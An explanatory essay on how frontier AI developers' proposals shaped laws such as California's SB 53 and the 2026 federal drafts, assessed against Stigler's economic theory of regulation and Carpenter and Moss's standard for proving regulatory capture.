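# Regulatory capture and reliance on industry expertise in drafting frontier AI law

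## How company proposals entered frontier AI law

Frontier AI law is the small body of legislation that governs the companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models. California enacted the first American statute of this kind in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. The European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act and a Code of Practice, and several bills and drafts have circulated in the US Congress during 2026. The companies were already doing or had already suggested much of what these texts require. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have published frameworks for federal legislation. In 2026 Anthropic also gave congressional offices a complete draft bill.

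The overlap between these laws and the regulated companies' own documents is an obvious reason to look for regulatory capture. Capture occurs when an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. But legislators need outside expertise on a new and technical subject, and many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for its developers.

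### What the laws cover and what they require

A frontier model is one of the most advanced general-purpose AI models of its time. California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), defines the term more precisely, by the amount of computation used in training. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the law first defines a "foundation model" as one with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. A foundation model becomes a frontier model when its training takes more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer.

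Lawmakers count computation because recent progress in AI has come mostly from "scaling", or spending more resources on training, so the models trained with the most computation have tended to be the most capable. Developers also know roughly how much computation they intend to use before a model exists, whereas dangerous abilities come to light only in testing, so legal duties can start early. But computation is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes less reliable as more efficient training lets developers reach the same abilities with fewer operations. The EU's AI Act sets a default threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and lets the regulator consider other factors, such as the number of business users.

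A developer's revenue gives lawmakers a rough idea of whether it can afford to comply, though it has no bearing on how dangerous its models are. SB 53 places its heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year, and requires only a short list of disclosures from smaller ones. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (Anthropic, 2025) gave the same reason for a cut-off, which was to spare start-ups and small developers whose models carry little risk. It suggested revenue of about $100 million a year, or research or capital spending of about $1 billion. A spending test covers well-funded laboratories that train very large models but sell little, which a revenue test misses.

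The central document in these laws is the safety framework, in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, describes how the company tests its models for misuse and dangerous autonomy, and sets capability thresholds at which it must have stronger safety and security measures in place.

A transparency regime makes such documents a legal requirement. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. With each new frontier model, it must release a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role outside evaluators played in them. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death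 or serious injury. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report dangers. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

SB 53 does not set a standard for how safe a model must be. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and protections, and the law requires it to follow them. A company can therefore comply by adopting an undemanding framework and keeping to it, but it must publish the framework, so critics can compare it with those of its competitors.

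### The sequence, 2023 to 2026

- In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Last Week in AI Policy's *Anthropic Unveils Transparency Rules for Frontier AI Models* (2025), no AI company had released such a policy before, and it soon set an industry standard.
- In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies accepted the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai. They undertook to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France.
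- Later in 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that went well beyond disclosure: it would have prohibited the release of models posing an unreasonable risk and required outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models without regard to where and how anyone used them.
- In June 2025 a working group that Newsom had convened after the veto published its final report. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and its themes included transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation.
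- On 7 July 2025 Anthropic published its transparency proposal, which it offered for use at federal, state or international level.
- On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, as the California governor's office announced in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026.
- New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 brought frontier developers under similar state laws.
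- On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, which Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined provision by provision. Anthropic issued a broader proposal of its own the same month.
- That same week Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft "Great American AI Act". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported its most disputed feature: preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law.
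- In July 2026 the two representatives followed it with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI.
- On 16 October 2026 the news outlet Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Within days, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the company promised to rewrite its wording on preemption.

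### Four routes from company text to statute

Companies have influenced these texts in four ways, which differ in how much of the final wording the company supplies and how easily outsiders can trace the company's influence.

One route into law is by example. A company adopts a practice, others copy it, and a legislature makes it compulsory. The safety framework took this path, from Anthropic's 2023 policy through the Seoul commitments to SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic described much of its new compliance document as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. It added that, under the law, developers could no longer quietly abandon their commitments as models grew more capable or competition intensified. SB 53 also lets developers publish the required report in a "system card", the technical document they already issued with new models. Industry practice can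 continue to affect compliance without another vote, because a large developer must describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework.

A company can also publish a proposal and hope that legislators take it up. In July 2025 Anthropic published a paper calling for a public safety framework, a system card at release, a ban on lying about compliance and an exemption for small developers. All four have counterparts in SB 53, but the similarity does not establish that one came from the other. Earlier in 2025, the governor's working group had put transparency at the centre of a draft report, and Anthropic commented that many of the draft's recommendations reflected practices it already followed. Company practice may therefore have shaped the working group's advice, and that advice may have shaped the bill, without the July proposal making much difference. The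 bill's formal sponsors were three advocacy organisations, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action.

Private comments on a pending bill are much harder to trace, because companies and trade associations send letters, meet legislators' staff and suggest changes to particular clauses mostly out of public view. The Assembly committee listed thirteen ways in which Wiener's bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns", including the removal of a requirement for independent audits. The committee also named the organisations that opposed the bill or wanted it amended, including the Chamber of Progress and TechNet, but its list of changes does not show who asked for each one. The record therefore supports the claim that objections changed the bill, but it does not establish how far any single developer was responsible.

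Finally, a company can write the whole bill, as Anthropic did with its 2026 draft. According to a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, federal policymakers wanted to see what the company's published ideas could look like as a bill, and Anthropic shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). This route gives a company the most control over wording, since a busy office can copy a finished clause. It also lets the company choose who sees the text, and the public read Anthropic's draft only because somebody leaked it.

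Companies sometimes take wording from existing law. Cimino said that the draft's definition of a serious enough risk, including the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion, came directly from California law. The House draft of June 2026 also took many provisions from state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. By 2026, a phrase shared by a company draft and a federal bill might have come from the company, or both might have copied it from California law, so shared wording is weak evidence of influence until someone has established which text came first.

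### Legislatures and agencies as targets

All four routes lead to a legislature, but the classic theory of regulatory capture was mostly about agencies, the commissions or departments to which legislatures hand the continuing work of regulating an industry. An agency deals with the same few firms year after year, depends on them for information, and does much of its work after public attention has moved on. Capture there tends to appear gradually, in lenient rules, slow enforcement or licences that keep newcomers out.

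A legislature works under different conditions from an agency. Its members face elections, hear from many interests at once, and vote in public, but they also have small staffs and many subjects to cover, which makes ready-made text attractive. Showing that an industry has captured a legislature also takes different evidence. An observer can measure an agency's decisions against the statute that created it, which states the agency's purpose. A legislature decides for itself what the public interest requires, so anyone who alleges capture needs an independent account of what a better law would have contained.

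California's two bills show how a law's design affects where industry would direct its influence. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance, update the law's scope by regulation and help set auditing standards. Developers would have had good reason to cultivate such a board. SB 53 has no equivalent. The Department of Technology may recommend new definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. This leaves industry less to capture after enactment, but it makes the drafting more important, because a weak clause stays in force until legislators change it. The federal proposals of 2026 would again give an agency a role. Anthropic's draft, for example, would make the Commerce Department responsible for asking a court to block a dangerous model.

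### Entrenchment or borrowed expertise

On the entrenchment reading, the leading developers have arranged for the law to require what they already do. Such a law requires little change from them, lets them point to their compliance when something goes wrong, and takes the place of a stricter law. California considered a stricter bill in 2024 but enacted a disclosure statute in 2025. Anthropic described SB 53 as formalising achievable practices that responsible laboratories already followed, which critics can cite as an admission. If a federal law then adopts the same modest terms and overrides the states, the leading developers will have set the standard for the whole country.

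One reading is that legislators borrowed expertise from developers because nobody had regulated frontier models before, tests for dangerous capabilities were new, and only developers had working safety frameworks. The governor's working group held that these companies have the most complete information about their models' capabilities and risks, and concluded that they should have to disclose it. On this view, legislators sensibly took a voluntary practice that outside experts found useful and made it binding on the firms that invented it. Safety organisations sponsored the bill, and several technology industry associations opposed it.

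A law may resemble company practice because companies entrenched their own interests or because they supplied useful knowledge, so the resemblance alone doesn't show which happened. The two explanations can be tested where independent experts' advice conflicts with developers' commercial interests, such as when experts recommend a duty that developers could carry out but would find expensive. If such duties keep disappearing from bills after developers object, and nobody gives a technical reason that disinterested specialists accept, entrenchment is the better explanation. If most of them survive, and legislators adopt company wording mainly where outside experts endorse it, the companies have been acting as a source of knowledge.

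Comparing a company's public and private positions offers another check. In its June 2026 proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic said that transparency alone was no longer sufficient and asked for government power to block dangerous models. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft bill the company was circulating by October would arguably make blocking a model harder than it is under existing law. Cimino answered that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted enacted, that it still aimed to create a workable power to block models, and that parts of the text needed improvement. Such a gap would be strong evidence of entrenchment if it recurred across companies and bills and always favoured the developer, but a single draft that its author agreed to revise after outsiders read it is much weaker evidence.

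## Stigler's economic theory of regulation

For much of the twentieth century, economists and lawyers explained regulation as a remedy for market failure. On this "public interest" view, legislatures created commissions to restrain monopolies or protect buyers, and the commissions did so reasonably well. By the 1960s, studies of airlines, trucking, railways and other industries had found many rules that kept prices high or competitors out. In 1971, the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually obtain regulation because they want it, and shape it mainly for their own benefit. He knew that some regulation, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, burdened the industries it covered, but he thought such cases exceptional.

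Before Stigler, political scientists had described agencies that came to serve the firms they regulated. The legal scholar Richard Posner objected in *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974) that they never explained why an industry strong enough to capture an agency could not have stopped the legislature from creating it. Stigler's theory avoids this problem because it covers legislatures as well as agencies, and allows that an industry may want the law in the first place.

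### What industries want from the state

Stigler treated regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. The state can lawfully do something that no firm can, which is to coerce people: it can tax them, or forbid them to trade except on its terms. An industry that can direct this power can raise its profits in ways that it could not manage alone. He listed four benefits that an industry might seek:

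- A direct subsidy. American airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments by 1968, in some cases without carrying any mail.
- Control over the entry of new rivals. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk (major long-distance) airline since its creation in 1938.
- Control over substitutes and complements, meaning products that compete with the industry's own and products that customers use alongside them. Butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread.
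- Price-fixing. A ban on paying interest on demand deposits, the ordinary accounts from which customers can withdraw at any time, spared banks from competing for those customers.

Stigler argued that industries usually prefer control over entry to cash subsidies. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which raised the cost of petroleum products by $5 billion a year or more. By his account, the oil industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but a cash subsidy would have attracted new refiners, and the existing ones would have had to share it. He therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to limit entry, and to prefer cash only where new firms would be slow to appear.

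The political process limits these benefits. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so under the oil quota the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. Legal procedure is slow and expensive. Outsiders also influence decisions, as when small towns obtained television channels that a profit-maximising industry would have placed elsewhere.

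### Why politicians supply it

Few industries have enough voters to win a referendum, and Stigler thought that an informed public would have voted down the oil quota. But citizens vote rarely, and on many issues at once, so they have little reason to study any one issue. Political parties constantly need votes and resources, and an industry can offer campaign contributions, fund-raisers, jobs for party workers and legal business for a legislator's firm. A legislator who denies ten large industries their favours gives each a strong reason to finance a replacement, while the voters who benefit may never notice.

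The economist Mancur Olson had explained in 1965 why a large group whose members each have little at stake can lose to a small group whose members each have a lot. Suppose a rule would give five firms $8 million each and cost ten million consumers $6 each. The firms would gain $40 million and consumers would lose $60 million. If a lobbying campaign costs $2 million, any one of the firms would profit by paying for all of it. Consumers could match that spending with 20 cents each. But no single contribution will decide the outcome, and a consumer who gives nothing still enjoys the lower price if the others win, so most will give nothing (the "free-rider" problem). Many will never hear of the rule, because finding out about it would take more than $6 worth of their time.

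Large groups can sometimes compete with small ones. Posner pointed out that a trade association with 10,000 members can collect a dollar from each and raise as much as one whose ten members pay $1,000 each. Raising money is hardest for people who, like most consumers, have no organisation to collect it.

### Two tests: trucks and licences

Stigler first tested the theory on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. He expected higher limits in states where many farmers owned trucks, because farmers were politically powerful. He also expected higher limits where railways carried goods over long distances, because trucks competed mainly on short hauls, and where the roads could bear heavier trucks.

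For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation among the 48 states, all in the expected direction. Each extra 100 miles in the average rail haul was associated with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheel trucks, the factors accounted for about a quarter of the variation, and the effect of road quality was not statistically significant, although Stigler described all three effects as significant. Laws in Texas and Louisiana were more direct evidence of the railways' influence. Both states limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

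Stigler's second test concerned occupational licensing, which restricts entry to an occupation. For each of eleven occupations, from barbers to lawyers, he tested whether states introduced licensing earlier where the occupation made up more of the workforce and where more of its members worked in large cities. Larger occupations have more votes, and people who work near each other can organise more easily. Only nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant. All nine had the expected sign, but he conceded that the results were "not robust".

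The higher truck weight limits may also have served the public. In *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, a later assessment, Carrigan and Coglianese report the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that thinly populated states would have both longer rail hauls and less danger from heavy trucks, so they could have set higher limits in the public interest. Similarly, licensing might have come first where the most people used a service and so the public had the most to lose from bad practitioners. Stigler showed that the rules fitted certain industries' interests, but not that they conflicted with the public's.

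### Peltzman's compromise

If industries can outbid the public, they might be expected to get everything they ask for. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, put the theory into mathematical form and reached a different conclusion. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, considered a regulator who sets an industry's price and wants as large a political majority as possible. The majority, M, depends on the price, p, and the industry's profit, π:

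M = M(p, π)

Support falls as the price rises, because consumers object, and rises with profit, because producers are grateful. Profit itself depends on the price and on production costs, c, so that π = f(p, c). The regulator does best where

−M_p / f_p = M_π

Here M_p is the change in support from a small rise in price, f_p is the change in profit from the same rise, and M_π is the support gained from a small rise in profit. The left side is the support the regulator gains by cutting the price enough to cost the industry one dollar. The right side is the support it loses when the industry loses that dollar. The regulator gains support overall by cutting the price if the left side is larger, and by raising it if the right side is larger.

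The industry cannot expect the full monopoly price. Profit peaks at that price, so a small cut costs producers almost nothing and still pleases consumers.

Suppose, for example, that a product costs $2 to make and that customers buy 10,000 units minus 1,000 for every dollar of the price. Competition would push the price towards $2, whereas a monopolist would charge $6 and earn $16,000. Suppose also that the regulator gains one vote for every $1,000 of profit and loses two for every dollar added to the price. Cutting the price from $6 to $5 reduces profit by $1,000, so the regulator loses one vote and gains two. Cutting it again to $4 reduces profit by another $3,000, which would lose three votes and gain two, so the regulator stops at $5. The price would be $6 only if no voter minded paying more, and $2 only if profits brought no support.

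Peltzman also expected regulation to appear most often in industries with fast-growing demand or productivity, because these offer politicians more wealth to redistribute. His examples were electricity and telephones in the early twentieth century, and trucking and airlines in the 1930s and 1940s.

The model also works for a safety rule if its strictness, s, takes the place of price. Support now rises with strictness, and profit depends on strictness through some function g, so that M = M(s, π) and π = g(s). The politician tightens the rule until

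M_s = −g′(s) × M_π

At that point, the support gained from making the rule slightly stricter equals the support lost through lower profits. Mild rules may instead raise profits by reassuring customers or burdening rivals, in which case the industry itself wants some regulation. Its preferred rule maximises profit, where g′(s) = 0. Tightening the rule slightly beyond that point barely reduces profit and still pleases voters, so the law should end up stricter than the industry would like but laxer than the public would.

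This result depends on voters noticing how strict the rule is. Anyone can read a price, but few people can judge whether a testing requirement is demanding. Where voters cannot judge a rule's strictness, making it stricter wins little support, and the outcome should be closer to what the industry wants. The model therefore predicts compromise on a law's visible features and more industry influence over its technical details.

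### Bootleggers and Baptists

Politicians also need a public justification for what they do, and sincere campaigners can supply one. The economist Bruce Yandle noticed this in the late 1970s, while reviewing proposed federal regulations for the Council on Wage and Price Stability. He had expected industry to welcome his efforts to remove costly rules, but some companies were afraid he would succeed. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) named the pattern after laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day.

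Yandle returned to the idea sixteen years later in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, arguing that the moral campaigners care most about a law's purpose and the profit-seekers about its details. Bootleggers, for example, would back a ban on Sunday sales but not a ban on Sunday drinking. His main example was the 1977 Clean Air Act amendments, which required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers to clean its exhaust gases, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups approved. So did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States, because the rule removed much of the advantage of cleaner western coal. He listed several signs of such an alliance, including stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, "grandfather" clauses that exempt existing firms, and rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result.

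A Sunday closing law can benefit the public even if bootleggers profit from it, provided it reduces the harm from drinking by enough. Carrigan and Coglianese criticised Stigler on this ground, saying that he had assumed a conflict between private and public interests without establishing it. Self-interested support is better treated as a reason to examine a law's details than as proof that the law is bad. The scrubber rule looks suspicious because a limit on emissions would have let power stations use cleaner coal, which could have served the same purpose more cheaply.

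### The theory's record

Posner considered the economic theory the most promising account of regulation available in 1974, but thought the evidence for it was weak. He called it so "spongy" that almost any observation could fit it. Carmaking, for example, had few firms and many employees, so it should have been able to organise easily and command many votes, yet it had failed to prevent safety and emission controls. A defender of the theory could reply that such a concentrated industry needed less help from government.

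He also found that researchers had mostly studied industries that seemed likely to support the theory, instead of a random sample of laws. Only three studies had tested its specific predictions, and only the one on trucks clearly supported it. The consumer and safety laws of the period, on matters such as lending and packaging, had no obvious industry sponsor. The theory also could not explain why politicians always defend regulation in the language of the public interest, which must serve some purpose if they bother to use it.

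Deregulation was a larger problem for Stigler's theory. Airlines and trucking had been two of his main examples of industries protected from new competitors, and Congress removed much of that protection in 1978 and 1980. Levine (1981), in *Revisionism Revised?*, wrote that theories like Stigler's neither predicted nor explained such reforms very well. He proposed reviving the public interest theory in a modified form, in which legislators and agencies try to serve the general welfare, interest groups sometimes mislead them, and the resulting mistakes tend to be discovered and corrected. The public gained substantially from deregulation. Kroszner and Hahn (1989), in *The mismanagement of air transport*, estimated that airline deregulation alone might be saving more than $15 billion a year.

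Supporters of the economic theory could answer that the industries' interests had changed. Yandle argued that rising fuel prices, population shifts and new aircraft had made the old airline rules less valuable to the firms they protected. But he also gave some credit to published research and to reforming officials such as Alfred Kahn at the Civil Aeronautics Board, and so conceded part of Levine's case. The reforms count against any claim that a protected industry can keep its protection indefinitely. They are weaker evidence against Peltzman's version, in which the bargain shifts as costs and demand change, although that version did not predict them either.

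Later writers have also questioned the theory's account of government. Carrigan and Coglianese noted that Stigler made little distinction between legislators and agency staff, who face different incentives, and that officials may care about their agency's mission as well as their careers. An inspector who spends less time on an established firm may have been captured, or may have learned that the firm obeys the rules. An essay in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, criticized him for treating regulators as either subservient to business or untouched by it. Carrigan and Coglianese pointed out, however, that his statistical work treated influence as a matter of degree, since it measured how heavy a truck each state allowed.

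In *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture*, a chapter in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the historian William Novak challenged an assumption often made by writers on capture, that the founders of American regulatory agencies gave little thought to business influence. According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, he argued that the conflict between public and private interests had always been central to the design of regulatory commissions. According to a summary of the chapter, reformers created agencies largely to prevent or get around undue influence in legislatures.

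### What the theory predicts for frontier AI law

A developer that sincerely feared a catastrophe would ask for regulation, and so would one that wanted to hold back its competitors. The request alone cannot separate the two. The theory is more useful for its predictions about who asks for rules, what form they take and who objects:

- The largest frontier developers should ask for regulation, particularly those that already have safety frameworks and compliance staff. There are few of them and each has a great deal at stake, so they can easily pay for lobbying. They should also disagree with one another about the details, since each gains most from a rule modelled on its own practices.
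- They should prefer rules that burden competitors to subsidies that newcomers could share. The most valuable would be a licence that a developer needs before training or releasing a model. Other candidates are compliance costs that are the same for firms of every size, standards that prescribe the incumbents' own methods, and easier terms for models already on sale. Exempting small developers would count against this prediction, unless the exemption left out the firms most likely to catch up. Whether existing AI rules do raise barriers to entry is a separate, empirical question.
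- They should seek limits on substitutes, such as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and public support for complements such as electricity supply.
- They should prefer one national law to separate state laws. Stigler found that states had not fully licensed any of the occupations with a national market, and he argued that nobody can effectively regulate only part of a market. This preference is weak evidence of capture, because a single law also costs less to comply with.
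- The resulting law should be a compromise that is strictest where the public can see it and most favourable to developers in its technical definitions. It should become stricter after a well-publicised accident.
- Opposition should come from groups that are small enough to organise and would bear concentrated costs. These include developers just large enough for the law to cover, companies that release open-weight models, investors in start-ups and large business customers. Ordinary users should be mostly silent. Safety advocates should side with the leading developers on whether to have a law at all, then part company with them over its contents.

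If the leading developers consistently supported rules that cost them more than their rivals, or opposed rules that would mainly hamper their rivals, that would be evidence against the theory. Strict duties that apply only to the largest companies are a good test, because a company seeking protection from smaller competitors has no reason to want them.

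## Carpenter and Moss's test for capture

George Stigler wrote in 1975 that where a policy's announced goals did not match what it did, "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". On this reasoning, an industry that gains from a rule probably wanted it and arranged to get it. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian of economic policy, argue in their edited collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that writers on regulation have relied on this inference for decades and that people diagnose capture far too easily. They propose a stricter standard of proof.

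### Why diagnoses go wrong

The economist Roger Noll had already pointed out that almost every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. An industry may win because it lobbied, but it may also win by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because a rule that serves the public happens to suit the firms it covers.

Carpenter and Moss gave examples of scholars who inferred capture without considering other explanations. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms that had paid to meet limits on cotton dust in the workplace had stopped asking for changes to the rule. He attributed this to the cost of compliance, which kept new competitors out. Carpenter and Moss replied that rules also survive because the public supports them, or because American institutions make any law hard to change. The economists Ann Bartel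 and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that safety and environmental rules hurt small firms most, and called regulation a "predatory device". But a rule with large fixed costs will hurt small firms most regardless of who wrote it or why.

One of the most quoted documents in the literature has a similar weakness. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission created by the act would satisfy the public's demand for supervision and, as it grew older, would come to share the railroads' view. The letter is good evidence of what a well-connected lawyer expected, but it is not evidence that the commission behaved that way.

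Carpenter and Moss compared such reasoning to a murder inquiry. If neighbours heard a son quarrel with his father days before the father was killed, the police should question the son, but no court should convict him on the quarrel alone. People who allege capture often demand that the government abolish the rule or the agency, so if they are wrong, the public may lose a rule that was protecting it.

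### The definition

Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture as a result or process in which an industry, by its own "intent and action", directs regulation "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards its own. The definition covers regulation "in law or application", so an industry can capture a legislature writing a statute as well as an agency enforcing one. They use "industry" for convenience and accept that a labour union or an activist group could also capture a rule.

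The definition covers rules that are too weak as well as rules that keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss call capture that weakens rules "corrosive capture", and most complaints about SB 53, California's frontier AI law, are about this kind.

In a 2006 review of the literature, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó gave two other definitions of capture. Broadly, it is the process by which special interests affect any kind of state intervention, including taxes and foreign policy. Narrowly, it is the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies meant to control them. The broad definition covers almost any law on a contested subject, even one that lobbying improved. It certainly covers SB 53, since companies, unions and safety groups all lobbied on it. SB 53 does not fit the narrow definition, because a legislature wrote the law and the companies it regulates compete with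 one another.

Carpenter and Moss's definition falls between Dal Bó's narrow and broad definitions. It applies to legislatures and competitive industries, which the narrow definition leaves out, but it requires harm to the public and deliberate action by the industry, which the broad definition does not.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Suppose that the best available rule would bring the public a net benefit of $100 million a year, compared with having no rule. If lobbying reduces the benefit to $60 million, the capture is weak, because the public is still better off with the rule than without it. If lobbying turns the benefit into a loss of $20 million, the capture is strong, and the public would do better to abolish the rule or replace it entirely. The test depends on the rule's effect on the public, not the motive of the people who wrote it, so a rule written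 wholly to please an industry could still be a case of weak capture. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter wrote that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are subject to some undue influence and so to weak capture, and that they suspected strong capture was far less common.

### What an accuser has to show

From the definition, Carpenter and Moss derived a standard of proof with three parts. Anyone who alleges capture should:

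- give a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one that is specific enough for critics to show that it is wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry acted, with intent, to bring about the shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss let anyone alleging capture choose how to measure the public interest. They asked only that the accuser defend the choice, so that others can argue with it. Some people would use the repeated decisions of democratic majorities, and others the cost-benefit calculations of welfare economics.

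The standard is hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss thought the US case that came closest to meeting it was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new long-distance airlines out of the market for four decades. Even there, they found that proof of the airlines' part in the policy "remains elusive". They admitted that requiring intent may miss some real cases, but judged false accusations to be the more common error.

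*The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (Shapiro, 2012), prompted by the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, preferred a lighter burden of proof. Shapiro agreed that an agency may adopt a policy that industry favours without ignoring the public interest. But he argued that people should presume capture when an agency consistently adopts health, safety and environmental policies that regulated firms have proposed. This is a sensible rule of thumb for an agency with a long record, and it spares critics from proving what happened in private meetings. It is less useful for a single new statute, because one law cannot show that legislators consistently do what companies propose.

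### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, counts later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) towards the 10²⁶ operations that make a model a frontier model. A large developer's safety framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which it treats a capability as potentially catastrophic, the protections it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, and how it secures its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The company must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

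A large developer must publish a report with each new model and, normally every three months, send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. It must not punish protected whistleblowers. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-related details, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

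A protected whistleblower who suffers retaliation can sue the developer, and a court may award legal fees to one who wins. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty for breaches of the other duties. That penalty applies only to large developers and is capped at $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold. It covers failing to publish, failing to report, making false statements and departing from the company's own framework. The act leaves in place whatever other legal remedies exist for the harm a disaster causes. Some critics have nonetheless read the cap as the penalty for a disaster. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, arrived at $20,000 a life by dividing the cap by the 50 casualties in the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

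### Choosing a measure of the public interest

The obvious benchmark is the June 2025 report of the working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter 2024 bill than SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener announced in a press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that SB 53's new provisions drew on the group's recommendations, and the enacted law describes the group's principles as "sound". The group recommended disclosure of developers' risks and safety practices, incident reporting, third-party assessment, broad whistleblower protections, and a way to keep legal thresholds up to date.

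Measured against that report, SB 53's core duties do well, but its lack of audits and its narrow whistleblower protection do badly. The report is a poor guide to whether $1 million is too small a penalty because, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, it contained no serious discussion of legal liability. The report also warned against thresholds based on the size of the developer, since small companies can build powerful models, citing the Chinese firm DeepSeek as an example. SB 53's revenue threshold also departs from the experts' advice, but the main technology trade associations opposed that threshold.

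SB 1047 is a much more demanding benchmark, and SB 53 is weaker on nearly every point. SB 1047 would have required outside audits, banned the release of unreasonably risky models, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, with fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing for a first offence and 30 percent for a repeat offence. The maximum first fine for a model just over the threshold would have been about $10 million.

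The majority vote for SB 1047 in California's legislature does not establish that the bill represented the public interest. A year later the legislature also passed SB 53, by 57 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, and the governor who vetoed the stricter SB 1047 was himself elected. Relying on the votes also assumes that industry did not influence them, which is the point in dispute. Newsom gave a reason for his veto that did not depend on the cost to developers, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models might give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. People who accept that argument will not regard SB 1047 as the standard for the public interest.

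Advocates disagreed about SB 53. Tracy Rosenberg of the privacy group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that if it were the only AI safety law California ever passed, it would be "nowhere near good enough". The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, had supported an early draft but was concerned by the final one. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also criticised the whistleblower provisions but credited the law with giving employees a secure channel for their concerns. Two of the bill's sponsors defended the result. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project described disclosure as "evidence-generating policy" that would help legislators target later rules, and Sunny Gandhi of the youth-led group Encode thought it right to balance public protection against companies' trade secrets.

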